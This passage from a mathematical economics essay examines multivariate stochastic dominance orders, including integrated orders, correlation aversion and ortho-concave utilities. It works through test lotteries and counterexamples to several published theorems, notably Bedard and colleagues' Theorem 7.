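- J(a₁, a₂) is no larger for X than for Y at any thresholds in the square.

The first condition concerns the marginals, the distributions of each component on its own, and it is not redundant. J counts only outcomes that fall below the thresholds in both components. B has no such outcomes for thresholds in the square, so its J is zero there. B would therefore dominate C under the second condition alone, but the first condition rules this out because each component of C is safer.

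Mosler and Scarsini do not need a separate condition on the marginals, because their thresholds range over the whole plane. When a₂ is above 1,

J(a₁, a₂) = J(a₁, 1) + (a₂ − 1)·I₁(a₁),

and for a large a₂ the second term decides the comparison. This is why C beats B at (½, 2). The two formulations describe the same order, provided that anyone who restricts the thresholds to the range of the outcomes also compares the marginals.

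### Where the boundary terms come from

Integrating by parts once in each variable gives Perez's formula for the first-order case:

E[u(X)] = u(1, 1) − ∫ u₁(s, 1)F₁(s) ds − ∫ u₂(1, t)F₂(t) dt + ∫∫ u₁₂(s, t)F(s, t) ds dt,

where F₁ and F₂ are the distribution functions of the components and the integrals run from 0 to 1. The two single integrals are boundary terms from the upper edges of the square, where F reduces to the distribution function of one component. For substitutes, lowering F raises all three integral terms, or at least leaves them unchanged.

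A second round of integration by parts gives

E[u(X)] = u − u₁I₁(1) − u₂I₂(1) + u₁₂J(1, 1)
 + ∫ [u₁₁(s, 1)I₁(s) − u₁₁₂(s, 1)J(s, 1)] ds
 + ∫ [u₂₂(1, t)I₂(t) − u₁₂₂(1, t)J(1, t)] dt
 + ∫∫ u₁₁₂₂(s, t)J(s, t) ds dt,

where functions without arguments take their values at (1, 1). With the signs for substitutes, no coefficient of I₁, I₂ or J is positive, so smaller integrals can only raise expected utility. The formula also shows why the class needs a fourth derivative. Each of the two attributes requires two rounds of integration, and each round adds a derivative.

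Perez's proof of the second-order case contains two slips. It drops the terms in I₁(1) and I₂(1) by assuming u vanishes near the edge of the square, but the only increasing utility that does so is zero everywhere. It also uses one-component integrals where J(s, 1) and J(1, t) belong. The theorem is still true because the correct terms have the right signs.

Proving the converse requires only three kinds of test utility: −(a₁ − x₁)₊, −(a₂ − x₂)₊ and the product −(a₁ − x₁)₊(a₂ − x₂)₊. Smooth members of the class approximate all of them, so if any condition fails, some utility in the class gives Y the higher expected utility. Gajdos and Weymark (2012), in *Introduction to inequality and risk*, credit Atkinson and Bourguignon with necessary and sufficient conditions. Muller points out that the 1982 paper proved only sufficiency and treated the converse as an obvious extension of the one-risk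 case. Muller supplies the missing proof.

The 1974 and 1982 papers assumed continuous distributions. Perez replaces the integrals by sums over a grid and so extends the sufficient conditions to all distributions on a bounded region, including discrete ones such as the test lotteries. On the four corners of the square, the first-order formula becomes

E[u(X)] = u(1, 1) − F(1, 0)·[u(1, 1) − u(1, 0)] − F(0, 1)·[u(1, 1) − u(0, 1)] + F(0, 0)·[u(1, 1) + u(0, 0) − u(1, 0) − u(0, 1)].

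A, B and D all have F(1, 0) = F(0, 1) = ½, so only the last term differs between them. F(0, 0) is ½ for A, ¼ for D and 0 for B. The bracket is negative or zero for substitutes, so B ranks first, and positive or zero for complements, so A ranks first.

For complements, a lower F raises the boundary terms but reduces the double integral, so the two effects can offset each other. Perez therefore rewrites the formula with boundary terms from the lower edges of the square. The double integral then becomes −∫∫ u₁₂(s, t)·[1 − S(s, t)] ds dt, and all the terms again move in the same direction. Bedard and colleagues later chose the same function, 1 − S. Comparing its integrals over a rectangle that starts at (0, 0) is equivalent to comparing E[min(X₁, a₁)·min(X₂, a₂)], the average product of two capped amounts.

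In the second-order version for complements, A and C each dominate B and D, but neither dominates the other. A person with utility x₁x₂ prefers A, while a risk-averse person who cares about only one of the goods prefers C. So this order also fails the first check, but at A instead of B. Unlike this order, the integral of S from above ranks A above C.

### Keeping bad outcomes apart

The condition u₁₂ ≤ 0 is equivalent to correlation aversion. Start from any bundle (x₁, x₂) and consider possible gains h₁ and h₂ in the two goods. A correlation-averse person prefers an even chance of one gain or the other to an even chance of both or neither:

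u(x₁ + h₁, x₂) + u(x₁, x₂ + h₂) ≥ u(x₁, x₂) + u(x₁ + h₁, x₂ + h₂).

With x = (0, 0) and gains of 1, this is the preference for B over A. Mosler and Scarsini trace it to Richard (1975), who called it multivariate risk aversion.

Despite this name, the preference has nothing to do with concavity. All four combinations occur on the unit square, even among increasing utilities:

| Utility | Correlation-averse | Concave | A | B | C |
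|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| min(x₁ + x₂, 1) | Yes | Yes | ½ | 1 | 1 |
| −(1 − x₁)(1 − x₂) | Yes | No | −½ | 0 | −¼ |
| min(x₁, x₂) | No | Yes | ½ | 0 | ½ |
| x₁x₂ | No | No | ½ | 0 | ¼ |

The two attitudes are independent because they concern different gambles. Correlation aversion is a preference between lotteries with the same marginals, so it depends only on how the goods are paired. Concavity concerns the choice between a gamble and its average, so it requires C to be at least as good as both A and B. The order based on J includes the second person's preferences but not the third's, so it neither implies the increasing concave order nor follows from it.

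Epstein and Tanny (1980), in *Increasing Generalized Correlation*, described correlation in terms of moves of probability. Each move takes the same probability from each of the two corners of a rectangle where one good is high and the other low, and adds that probability to each of the two corners where both are high or both are low. The marginals stay the same, but the goods become more strongly associated. Correlation-averse people dislike every such move. Moving ¼ from each outcome of B gives D, and moving ½ gives A. Gajdos and Weymark report that Epstein and Tanny, and independently Tchen (1980), proved that a finite sequence of these moves leads from one discrete distribution to another with the same marginals exactly when the second has at least as high an F everywhere.

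The third and fourth derivatives are harder to justify. Eeckhoudt, Rey and Schlesinger (2006) interpret them through simple lotteries. Suppose that something bad will happen to a person's wealth in one of two equally likely states, and something bad to their health in one of the two as well. The person can choose whether the two misfortunes occur in the same state or in different ones. A misfortune can be a fixed loss or independent noise with mean zero. Preferring different states then corresponds to the following signs, with wealth as the first attribute:

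| Misfortune in wealth | Misfortune in health | Sign |
|---|---|---|
| Loss | Loss | u₁₂ ≤ 0 |
| Loss | Noise | u₁₂₂ ≥ 0 |
| Noise | Loss | u₁₁₂ ≥ 0 |
| Noise | Noise | u₁₁₂₂ ≤ 0 |

A person may face both a loss of wealth and noise in health. The harm from small noise in health is roughly proportional to −u₂₂. If this harm is smaller at higher wealth, meaning that u₂₂ rises with wealth (u₁₂₂ ≥ 0), the person prefers the noise to come when wealth is intact. Economists call this preference cross-prudence, and they call the preference for keeping two sources of noise apart cross-temperance.

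All four rows express a preference for combining good with bad. In *Multivariate concave and convex stochastic dominance*, Denuit, Eeckhoudt, Tsetlin and Winkler build a class of utilities on one such preference and obtain a risk-seeking class by reversing it. In *Multivariate Almost Stochastic Dominance*, Tsetlin and Winkler (2018) also link the convex, risk-prone version to the opposite preference. In *Some consequences of correlation aversion in decision science*, Denuit, Eeckhoudt and Rey (2010) show how correlation aversion leads to concave orders of higher degree. For this argument, the good and bad alternatives must include risky amounts. Correlation aversion for fixed losses gives only the first row.

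Muller interprets the same signs ethically, replacing the two states with a society of two people. A planner would rather have each person bear one shock than have one person bear both. Muller expects these principles to be more widely accepted than their counterparts for individual risk, and cites an experiment by Deck and Schlesinger (2014) as evidence that high-order conditions are hard to justify for individuals. The fourth-derivative condition goes beyond the familiar idea that a planner should spread shocks across people, because it involves comparing two people who each face one source of noise with a pair in which one person faces both and the other none.

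Muller also relates the order to poverty measurement. For given poverty lines a₁ and a₂, J(a₁, a₂) is a joint poverty gap, up to a scale factor. It includes only people below both lines, with each person's two shortfalls multiplied together. X dominates Y in the order for substitutes if the joint poverty gap is no higher under X than under Y for every pair of lines, and the poverty gap in each attribute is no higher for every single line.

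### What the fourth derivative excludes

The condition on u₁₁₂₂ excludes some people who are both risk-averse and correlation-averse. Compare two lotteries:

- K pays (0, ½), (1, ½), (½, 0) or (½, 1) with equal probability.
- L is an even chance of C or D.

Both start from (½, ½). K always adds noise to exactly one good, whereas L adds noise to both goods or to neither. They have the same marginals, and J is larger for L by ⅛·d(a₁)·d(a₂), where

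d(a) = a₊ − 2(a − ½)₊ + (a − 1)₊.

This is never negative, because z₊ is convex. So K dominates L in the order based on J. But a person with utility min(x₁ + x₂, 1) has an expected utility of ¾ from K and 7/8 from L. Under L the total is at least 1 unless D pays (0, 0), which happens with probability 1/8. Under K the total is ½ with probability ½.

This utility is concave and correlation-averse, but it is not in the class for substitutes. For a smooth utility φ(x₁ + x₂), the derivative u₁₁₂₂ is the fourth derivative of φ, so the class restricts attitudes to risk in the total well beyond concavity. Denuit and Mesfioui (2010) show in *Generalized Increasing Convex and Directionally Convex Orders* that, in the direction used here, dominance in the integrated order for n goods implies only dominance of degree 2n for their sum. For two goods this is fourth-degree dominance, which is weaker than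 second-order dominance. Unlike weighted-sum dominance with non-negative weights, the integrated order therefore doesn't guarantee that the total is safer.

Dropping the conditions on the third and fourth derivatives removes this problem. This leaves the increasing inframodular utilities, whose second derivatives, including the mixed one, are all at most zero. Denuit and Mesfioui show, with convex functions in place of concave ones, that when all these utilities agree on a ranking, second-order dominance ranks the sums the same way, for any number of goods. Under this class, K and L are unranked. A, B, C and D keep the rankings they had under J, so B and C remain unranked.

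Müller and Scarsini, in work that Gajdos and Weymark summarise, argue that this is right. Adding mean-zero noise to a single risk always creates a chance of ending up worse off, but with several risks it need not create a chance of losing in every good at once. The noise that turns C into B always brings a gain in one good and a loss in the other, while the noise that turns C into A brings either two gains or two losses. Müller and Scarsini require aversion only to the second kind of noise, and prove that this leads to the inframodular class.

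Their argument gives a reason to accept an order that fails the first check. It is most convincing when a gain in one good helps make up for a loss in the other. It is less convincing for someone who needs both goods, such as a person with utility min(x₁, x₂). This person prefers C to B, but inframodularity excludes this utility function because its u₁₂ has the wrong sign.

### Higher degrees and more than two goods

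Denuit and Mesfioui place the orthant orders in a larger family with a separate degree for each attribute. In their convex version, the degrees s₁, …, sₙ require every partial derivative of u that takes at most sᵢ derivatives in attribute i to be non-negative. Degree 1 throughout gives the upper-orthant order, and degree 2 throughout gives the order based on integrals of S. A Taylor expansion in one variable at a time reduces the test to products in which each attribute contributes one of two kinds of factor:

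- a power xᵢᵏ, with k from 0 to sᵢ − 1, or
- a power (xᵢ − tᵢ)₊ raised to sᵢ − 1, for some threshold tᵢ ≥ 0.

Reversing the signs of the outcomes turns these into the concave versions.

The powers xᵢᵏ correspond to the boundary terms. With two attributes, setting k = 0 for one removes it from the product and leaves a comparison of the other alone. If X and Y each have independent components, X dominates Y exactly when each component of X dominates the corresponding component of Y in that component's degree, so the family requires no joint test.

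With more goods, the preferences become harder to describe. For three goods, the concave version at the first degree prefers the first of these lotteries, each with four equally likely outcomes:

- (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0), (0, 0, 1) or (1, 1, 1)
- (0, 0, 0), (1, 1, 0), (1, 0, 1) or (0, 1, 1)

Under both lotteries, any two of the goods are distributed like independent coin flips, so the ranking depends only on the joint distribution of all three. Mosler and Scarsini describe a preference for the first lottery as risk aversion because only the second contains the worst possible outcome. But only the first contains the best, so integrals of S, which depend on the probabilities of high outcomes, also favour the first. With two goods, however, F and S rank A and B in opposite orders. At the second degree, the class of utilities for three goods involves derivatives up to the sixth order.

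Muller claims to avoid this growth in complexity for two attributes by reducing them to the single number ρ = √(x₁² + x₂²). According to Muller, X dominates Y for all utilities whose derivatives alternate in sign in every direction up to the fourth order exactly when ρ(X) dominates ρ(Y) in the fourth degree. B and C are a counterexample. ρ is always 1 under B and about 0.71 under C, so B should dominate C. Yet the utility −e^(−x₁) − e^(−x₂) has all the required signs, and it averages −1.37 under B and −1.21 under C. The reduction fails because ρ is convex and is therefore higher for unequal bundles than for equal ones with the same total. Muller presents the reduction as one source of the method's power in an application to Egypt, which reports a continual improvement in income and education. That finding therefore needs checking against the two-attribute conditions.

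### Incentive contracts with several signals

The integrated order is useful in contract theory, where sign conditions are easier to verify than concavity. In the earlier example, an employer can pay a worker only according to signals x, which have distribution F(x|a) when the worker takes action a. The employer wants the worker to take action a*. Economists often require only that the worker cannot gain from small deviations from a*, and then assume that the worker cannot gain from large ones either. Kirkegaard (2017), in *A unifying approach to incentive compatibility in moral hazard problems*, shows when this assumption is justified by reducing the question to a comparison of two prospects.

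Under some contracts, small deviations from an action a* do not benefit the worker. For such a contract, we replace F(x|a), as a function of a, by its tangent at a* for each x, and do the same for the cost of the action, which is convex. In this artificial problem, the worker's expected utility is linear in a and has zero slope at a*, so for every action it equals the true expected utility at a*. Large deviations therefore do not benefit the worker if, for each action, the worker would prefer the tangent distribution to the true one. The tangent may not be a proper distribution function, but dominance results still apply after a suitable rescaling.

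The comparison then requires two conditions. First, the integral of F(y|a) over all y ≤ x must be convex in a for every x. A convex function lies above its tangents, so the tangent distribution has the smaller integral and dominates. The thresholds x must extend beyond the largest possible signals, or the condition leaves out the marginals. Second, the worker's utility from pay, as a function of the signals, must have the derivative signs that the integrated order requires. Kirkegaard derives these signs from conditions on the utility of money and on how the likelihood of each signal changes with the action. Logarithmic utility and utility with constant absolute risk aversion satisfy the conditions on the utility of money for any number of signals.

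Independent signals make both ingredients easier to obtain. The integral of F is then a product with one factor for each signal. If each factor is decreasing and convex in the action, so is the product, and it stays so if we add another such signal. Conlon's (2009) earlier condition, which uses all increasing sets instead of orthants, must fail once there are enough independent and identically distributed signals.

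Kirkegaard preferred the integrated order to the increasing concave order because the latter has no such test on F, and because concavity depends on the relative sizes of the second derivatives as well as their signs.

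## Majorization over lower sets applied to survival functions

The integrated orders sum F or S over rectangles, one for each pair of thresholds. Bedard and colleagues instead sum 1 − S over each lower set. This comparison comes from a branch of majorization theory that deals with partially ordered sets, and their definition of dominance is easiest to understand starting there.

### When positions matter

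Let h and g each assign a number to every element of a finite partially ordered set. Then h majorizes g if

- the total of h over any lower set is no larger than the total of g over the same set, and
- h and g have the same grand total.

If the elements are totally ordered, each lower set consists of the lowest k elements, and majorization over lower sets is the ordinary one-dimensional majorization of functions.

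In *Majorization on a partially ordered set*, Hwang (1979) extended majorization to partially ordered sets and proved a property that characterises it, using a theorem of Shapley about convex games, cooperative games where a player adds more to a larger coalition. Bedard and colleagues also cite Brualdi and Dahl (2013), *Majorization for Partially Ordered Sets*, for the same notion, and claim only that the notion is new to economics.

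Classical majorization sorts a list first, but here the numbers stay in their positions. On a ladder with two levels, (0, 4) majorizes (4, 0) because it has less at the bottom, but not the reverse. Under classical majorization, the two are equivalent. If no two elements are comparable, every subset is a lower set, and a function majorizes only itself. A later paper, *Majorization and Schur Convexity with Respect to Partial Orders*, notes that the earlier concept for partial orders did not capture the classic theory of symmetric functions, and develops a more general one. *Generalized Majorization Orderings and Applications* (Joe, 1993) reviews a family of orders that extend majorization to functions on quite general spaces. These orders keep the sorting, so they compare how unequal the values are and ignore where they occur.

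When h and g are the probabilities of outcomes, majorization over lower sets is full first-order dominance. X's probabilities majorize Y's exactly when no lower set is more probable under X than under Y. Bedard and colleagues get a second-order rule by applying the same comparison to 1 − S.

### Averaging along one coordinate at a time

Bedard and colleagues weight each cell of a grid by its probability. Their Theorem 1 states that if two functions h and g are non-decreasing in each coordinate, then h majorizes g if and only if a series of averaging steps turns h into g. Each step, which they call an orthogonal T-transform, partly or fully averages the values of two cells that differ in only one coordinate. They write out the proof for equally likely cells, so the weights can be omitted.

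Their example uses a 2 × 2 grid. Write (0 2; 4 6) for the function with 0 and 2 in the top row and 4 and 6 in the bottom row. The top-left cell is the lowest and the bottom-right cell the highest, while the other two are not comparable. Averaging within each row gives (1 1; 5 5). Averaging the 2 and the 4, which lie on a diagonal, gives (0 3; 3 6). The totals over the lower sets are:

| Lower set | (0 2; 4 6) | (1 1; 5 5) | (0 3; 3 6) |
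|---|---|---|---|
| Top-left cell | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Top row | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Left column | 4 | 6 | 3 |
| All but the bottom-right cell | 6 | 7 | 6 |
| Whole grid | 12 | 12 | 12 |

No total in the first column of totals exceeds the one next to it, so (0 2; 4 6) majorizes (1 1; 5 5). It does not majorize (0 3; 3 6), because the diagonal step takes one unit out of the matrix's left column, which is a lower set, and so reduces that set's total. An order that sorts the values first, like those Joe reviews, ranks (0 2; 4 6) above both of the other matrices.

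The theorem needs a restriction that its statement leaves out. In *Discrete Decreasing Minimization, Part II* (2018), a T-transform is a transfer from a larger entry to a smaller one of at most the gap between them. Transferring the whole gap swaps the two entries. Swaps are harmless in a list, but on a grid they make the forbidden matrix reachable:

1. Swap the 4 and the 6 in the bottom row, which gives (0 2; 6 4).
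2. Average the 2 and the 4 in the right column, which gives (0 3; 6 3).
3. Swap the entries of the bottom row again, which gives (0 3; 3 6).

All three steps stay within a row or a column, so the theorem as stated would allow them. But the last step moves three units from the bottom-left cell to the bottom-right cell, which is higher. The theorem holds if every step moves value from a higher cell to a lower one.

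With this restriction, most of the proof carries over from first-order dominance. Downward moves never reduce the total over a lower set. Conversely, if the lower-set inequalities hold, downward moves can transfer all the surplus from cells where h exceeds g to cells where h is less than g. Each transfer can be made one coordinate at a time.

We still have to show that these moves can be averaging steps, which never transfer more than the gap between two cells. On any route in the plan, let q be the first deficit cell and p the last surplus cell before it, so that h equals g at the cells between them. Let δ be the smallest of the surplus at p, the deficit at q and the amount planned for this stretch of the route. Since g is non-decreasing, h(p) is at least δ above the value at the next cell. After receiving δ, that cell is at least δ above the one after it, and so on down to q. Every move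 is therefore an averaging step. Each round uses up a surplus, a deficit or a planned amount, so the process ends after finitely many rounds.

The proof in Bedard and colleagues is shorter but incomplete. It starts by choosing a surplus cell and a deficit cell in the same row or column, but such a pair may not exist. For example, to get from (0 2; 2 6) to (1 2; 2 5), one unit has to move from the highest cell to the lowest, which takes two steps through a cell whose value is the same before and after.

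### The problem the tool was built for

Bedard and colleagues developed this technique for a principal who makes one decision that affects several agents, such as choosing the quality of a phone when one buyer knows about its processor and another about its screen. Truthful reporting is optimal for the agents only if the decision q is non-decreasing in each agent's report, but the principal's marginal benefit α may not be non-decreasing. They therefore replace α with a non-decreasing function that majorizes it and solve the problem without the constraint. For one agent, this is the "ironing" of Mussa and Rosen (1978). With two agents who each have two equally likely types, α = (6 0; 0 6) becomes (2 2; 2 6), the non-decreasing function closest to α in mean square. The non-decreasing functions that majorize α include a unique lowest one in the majorization order when there is one agent, but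 with two agents there can be many minimal ones, such as (1.5 1.5; 3 6) here. The right one is the closest to α in mean square.

### The definition of dominance

Bedard and colleagues show that, for one risk, Y is a mean-preserving spread of X exactly when doubly stochastic averaging turns the distribution function of X into that of Y. They look for a counterpart for several risks, and cite Levy's 2016 textbook *Stochastic Dominance* to support their statement that none existed.

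Let all outcomes lie in the unit cube [0, 1]ᴺ, where N is the number of goods. Definition 6 states that X dominates Y in the second order if

∫ [1 − S_X(z)] dz ≤ ∫ [1 − S_Y(z)] dz

when both integrals run over the same lower set Λ, for every lower set Λ of the cube, with equality when Λ is the whole cube. In other words, 1 − S_X majorizes 1 − S_Y.

The function 1 − S(z) is the probability that at least one component of the outcome is at most the corresponding component of z. It is non-decreasing in each component of z, as Theorem 1 requires. For one risk, it equals the distribution function F, every lower set is an interval starting at 0, and the definition reduces to the equal-mean version of second-order dominance.

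### The volume below the random point

The integral of 1 − S over a lower set is hard to picture, but a change in the order of integration gives it a simple meaning. Since Λ has the same volume for both prospects, we can drop the 1 and ask for the integral of S over Λ to be at least as large for X as for Y. S(z) is the expected value of an indicator that equals 1 when X exceeds z in every component. For a given outcome x, the points z that x exceeds in this way fill the box between the origin and x. Taking the expectation after integrating instead of before therefore gives

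∫ S_X(z) dz = E[v(X)],

where the integral runs over Λ and v(x) is the volume of the part of Λ that lies below x.

X dominates Y if, for every lower set, the average volume of the part of the set below the random point is at least as large under X as under Y, with equality for the whole cube. For the whole cube, the volume v(x) below a point x is the product of the components of x. With two goods, the equality condition is therefore E[X₁X₂] = E[Y₁Y₂], which replaces the condition of equal means.

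Each v is also a utility function, and with one risk these are the capped utilities. If Λ is the interval from 0 to t, the length of the part below x is min(x, t). With two goods, the shape of Λ determines how the utility levels off. The table gives four examples, with the expected values for the test lotteries C and D:

| Lower set Λ | Area of Λ below x | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both components at most ½ | min(x₁, ½)·min(x₂, ½) | 1/4 | 1/16 |
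| Triangle x₁ + x₂ ≤ 1 | x₁x₂ − ½[(x₁ + x₂ − 1)₊]² | 1/4 | 1/8 |
| All but the upper-right quarter | x₁x₂ − (x₁ − ½)₊(x₂ − ½)₊ | 1/4 | 3/16 |
| Whole square | x₁x₂ | 1/4 | 1/4 |

### Why C dominates D

C's average area is at least as large as D's for every lower set in the table, and the same holds for every other lower set. C always pays (½, ½), so its average area is the area of the part of Λ where both components are at most ½. The area below D's payoff is zero unless D pays (1, 1), when all of Λ lies below it. This happens with probability ¼, so D's average is a quarter of the area of Λ.

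Halving both coordinates of every point in Λ gives a copy of Λ with a quarter of its area. Each new point is no larger than the original in either component, so it is still in Λ, and it also lies in the half-size square. The part of Λ inside the half-size square therefore has at least a quarter of Λ's area, and C's average is at least as large as D's. If Λ is the whole square, the copy fills the half-size square and the averages are equal, so C dominates D. The same argument with N goods and a factor of 2⁻ᴺ shows that a sure ½ of each good dominates N independent fair coins.

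Theorem 1 gives a second way to derive the result. If we cut the unit square into quarters, with rows for the first component and columns for the second, then 1 − S is constant on each quarter for both lotteries, except on the outer edges of the square. Its values are (0 1; 1 1) for C and ¾ everywhere for D. Averaging within the rows of C's matrix gives (½ ½; 1 1), and averaging within the columns then gives ¾ everywhere. The intermediate matrix also belongs to a lottery, which pays ½ of the first good for certain and 0 or 1 of the second with even odds. Each averaging step replaces a sure amount of one good with a coin flip and leaves the other good unchanged.

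Adding noise to one good always makes a prospect worse if the noise has mean zero given the amounts of both goods. We can show this with the area functions. Raising x₁ slightly adds a thin vertical slice to the part of Λ below x. Because Λ is a lower set, slices further to the right are never taller, so v is concave in x₁ when x₂ is fixed, and in x₂ when x₁ is fixed. The noise therefore cannot raise the average of v for any lower set. It also leaves E[X₁X₂] unchanged, since x₁x₂ is linear in each good. So the original prospect dominates the noisy one, and still does if we repeat the step, adding noise to either good each time.

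### Ortho-concave utilities

Bedard and colleagues describe the people behind their order as having ortho-concave utilities. Take a smooth utility u and any non-empty group of goods. Set the goods outside the group to zero, and differentiate u once with respect to each good in the group. If this mixed derivative is non-increasing in each good in the group, for every possible group, u is ortho-concave. With two goods there are three groups, and the conditions are:

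- u₁(x₁, 0) is non-increasing in x₁.
- u₂(0, x₂) is non-increasing in x₂.
- u₁₂(x₁, x₂) is non-increasing in both x₁ and x₂.

With N goods there are 2ᴺ − 1 groups. None of the conditions requires u to be increasing. They also don't fix the sign of u₁₂, so the goods may be complements or substitutes.

An ortho-concave utility is concave in each good separately, but need not be concave in the whole bundle. The first condition gives u₁₁ ≤ 0 when x₂ = 0, and the third gives u₁₁₂ ≤ 0, so u₁₁ ≤ 0 for every x₂. The area functions v all satisfy the conditions for ortho-concavity, except for smoothness. They are zero whenever one of the goods is zero, so the first two conditions hold, and their mixed derivative is 1 inside Λ and 0 outside. They are not smooth at the boundary of Λ, but smooth ortho-concave functions approximate them.

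Cobb-Douglas utilities, a standard form in economics, also belong to the class if no exponent exceeds 1. With two goods they have the form x₁^β₁·x₂^β₂. If both exponents are positive, the utility is zero when either good is missing, so again only the third condition matters. The mixed derivative is

β₁β₂·x₁^(β₁−1)·x₂^(β₂−1).

With exponents of at most 1, neither power in this expression is positive, so the derivative never rises as either good increases. Concavity in the whole bundle requires the stronger condition that the exponents add up to at most 1. With exponents of ¾ each, for example, doubling both goods multiplies utility by about 2.8, so the utility is not concave. C is at least as good as D under all these utilities. D's expected utility is always ¼, while C's is 2 to the power −(β₁ + β₂), which is at least ¼ and equals ¼ only when the utility is x₁x₂.

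Under the third condition, u₁₂₂ ≤ 0, so noise in the second good does at least as much harm when the first good is plentiful as when it is scarce. This is the opposite of cross-prudence, the preference for facing health risks when wealth is intact. Suppose a person has utility √(x₁x₂), where x₁ is wealth and x₂ is health, and starts with wealth 1 and health ½. There are two equally likely states. Wealth falls to ¼ in one of them, and a coin flip between 0 and 1 replaces health in either the same state or the other one. Expected utility is about 0.48 if both happen in the same state and about 0.43 if they happen in different states. The person prefers to face the health risk when poor, because health matters less to them then.

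Atkinson and Bourguignon's second-order class for complements has the same signs for u₁₁, u₂₂, u₁₁₂ and u₁₂₂. All its utilities are therefore ortho-concave, but it also requires u₁, u₂, u₁₂ and u₁₁₂₂ to be non-negative. Agreement among all ortho-concave utilities is thus the stricter requirement, and the difference shows up in the sets over which one integrates. Let

- X pay (½, ½) with probability 4/5 and (1, 1) with probability 1/5,
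- Y pay (½, 1) or (1, ½) with probability 2/5 each and (0, 0) with probability 1/5.

The average product of the two components is 2/5 under both prospects, and each component has mean 3/5 under both. For the rectangle with upper corner (a₁, a₂), X's average area exceeds Y's by

⅕·min(a₁, 1 − a₁)·min(a₂, 1 − a₂),

which is never negative. Each component is also safer under X, so X dominates Y in Atkinson and Bourguignon's order. But for the lower set that omits only the upper-right quarter of the square, X's average area is 7/20 and Y's is 8/20. X therefore does not dominate Y in the lower-set order. Under this last utility, once a person has half a unit of each good, having more of one no longer adds to the value of the other. X's best outcome, (1, 1), therefore gains less than it does under the utility x₁x₂.

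### Theorem 7 and its proof

Theorem 7 in Bedard and colleagues is meant to generalise Rothschild and Stiglitz's result to several risks. It states that the following conditions are equivalent:

1. X dominates Y in the sense of Definition 6.
2. An orthogonal doubly stochastic operator, which averages along one coordinate at a time, turns 1 − S_X into 1 − S_Y.
3. E[u(X)] ≥ E[u(Y)] for every ortho-concave utility u.

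The paper's proof connects the first and third conditions. The second condition extends Theorem 1 from a finite grid to the continuous cube, and the paper gives no separate argument for it.

To get from the first condition to the third, they integrate by parts once in each good. With two goods, we can write the result as

E[u(X)] = u(0, 0) + ∫ u₁(s, 0)S₁(s) ds + ∫ u₂(0, t)S₂(t) dt + ∫∫ u₁₂(s, t)S(s, t) ds dt,

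where S₁ and S₂ are the survival functions of the two components and all integrals run from 0 to 1. Bedard and colleagues use the equivalent form that starts from u(1, 1) and subtracts integrals of 1 − S. Unlike the formula for the integrated orders, this one needs no second round of integration by parts, because the definition already compares totals.

The double integral is at least as large for X as for Y. Since u₁₂ is non-increasing in both goods, it is a constant plus a mixture, with non-negative weights, of indicators of lower sets. The indicator of a lower set Λ contributes E[v(X)] to the double integral for X, and by the definition this is at least E[v(Y)], its contribution for Y. The constant may have either sign, but it contributes equally to both prospects because the integrals over the whole square are equal.

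Bedard and colleagues treat the two single integrals in the same way, taking the lower-set inequalities to hold on the edges of the square as well. That step needs each component of X to dominate the corresponding component of Y and have the same mean, but the equality in the definition fixes only the mean of the product.

The converse uses the area functions as test utilities. Suppose every person with an ortho-concave utility finds X at least as good as Y. For any lower set Λ, its area function v is ortho-concave or a limit of ortho-concave functions, so E[v(X)] ≥ E[v(Y)], which is the inequality for Λ. The mixed derivatives of x₁x₂ and −x₁x₂ are the constants 1 and −1. Constants are non-increasing, so both functions are ortho-concave, which gives the equality for the whole square.

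## What the lower-set definition ranks and what it leaves out

No later version of the paper by Bedard and colleagues seems to have closed the gap in the proof of Theorem 7. Two indexes of economics papers, EconPapers (updated in August 2025) and IDEAS (June 2026), list only the August 2023 version. The counterexamples, repairs and other calculations below are not from the paper.

### A gamble with half the mean

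Let lottery E pay (1, 1) with probability ¼ and (0, 0) otherwise. Its mean is (¼, ¼), half that of the sure bundle C. E and C still meet the definition's equality condition, because it concerns only the average product of the two components, which is ¼ for both.

As the definition is written, C dominates E. For any lower set Λ, all of Λ lies below E's payoff when E pays (1, 1), and none of it does otherwise. E's average area is therefore a quarter of the area of Λ, the same as D's, so the argument that C dominates D also shows that C dominates E.

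Theorem 7 is false as stated. It implies that everyone with an ortho-concave utility finds C at least as good as E, but the utility −x₁ is a counterexample. This utility is ortho-concave because its derivative in x₁ is the constant −1 and its mixed derivative is zero. Its expected value is −½ under C and −¼ under E. The theorem's averaging condition does not rule out the example, because 1 − S is ¾ everywhere inside the square for both D and E. The averaging steps that lead from C to D therefore also lead from C to E.

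The proof goes wrong when it applies the definition to lower sets that lie within an edge. An edge has no area, so the integral of 1 − S over any part of it is zero for every prospect, and the inequality becomes 0 ≤ 0. But the formula for expected utility contains the integral of u₁(s, 0)S₁(s) along the edge. For the utility −x₁, this term is −½ under C and −¼ under E.

Few people have the utility −x₁, which means disliking wealth, but people who like both goods can also disagree with the definition if a prospect may leave them with none of one good. D and E have the same survival function inside the square, so each dominates the other by this definition. But D is better than E in the full first-order sense, and someone with utility x₁ gets ½ on average from D and only ¼ from E.

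The definition even ranks a sure (¼, 1) above D. Shrinking Λ to a quarter of its width gives a copy that lies inside Λ and below (¼, 1). The copy has a quarter of Λ's area, which is D's average. If the person with utility x₁ followed this ranking, they would lose half of their expected wealth.

These rankings arise because S, inside the square, counts only outcomes with a positive amount of both goods. If health is fixed at 0, S is zero inside the square for every distribution of wealth, and a sure wealth of 1 is equivalent to a sure wealth of 0. If health is fixed at any positive level, the definition reduces to the equal-mean version of second-order dominance for wealth.

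### Continuous prospects and the choice of zero

Bedard and colleagues state Theorem 7 for prospects with densities, which put no probability on single points or on the edges. C and E do not have densities, but the theorem also fails for prospects that do.

Take a random vector X with two components and multiply both by the same random number T, where T is non-negative, independent of X and has E[T²] = 1. The average product does not change, because

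E[(TX₁)(TX₂)] = E[T²]·E[X₁X₂] = E[X₁X₂].

X dominates TX as long as TX stays inside the square. For a fixed outcome x, the box below tx has area proportional to t², and each small increase in t adds an L-shaped layer to it. Because Λ is a lower set, the share of the layer that lies in Λ never rises as t grows from 0. The area of Λ below tx is therefore a concave function of t², so by Jensen's inequality its average over T is at most its value at t = 1.

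Unless T is constant, E[T²] = 1 implies E[T] < 1, so multiplying X by T lowers the means of both components. Someone with utility −x₁ therefore prefers TX, although X dominates it. For example, let X be uniform on the square from (0, 0) to (½, ½), and let T² be uniform between 0 and 2. Then X and TX both have densities, and each component has mean 0.25 under X and about 0.236 under TX.

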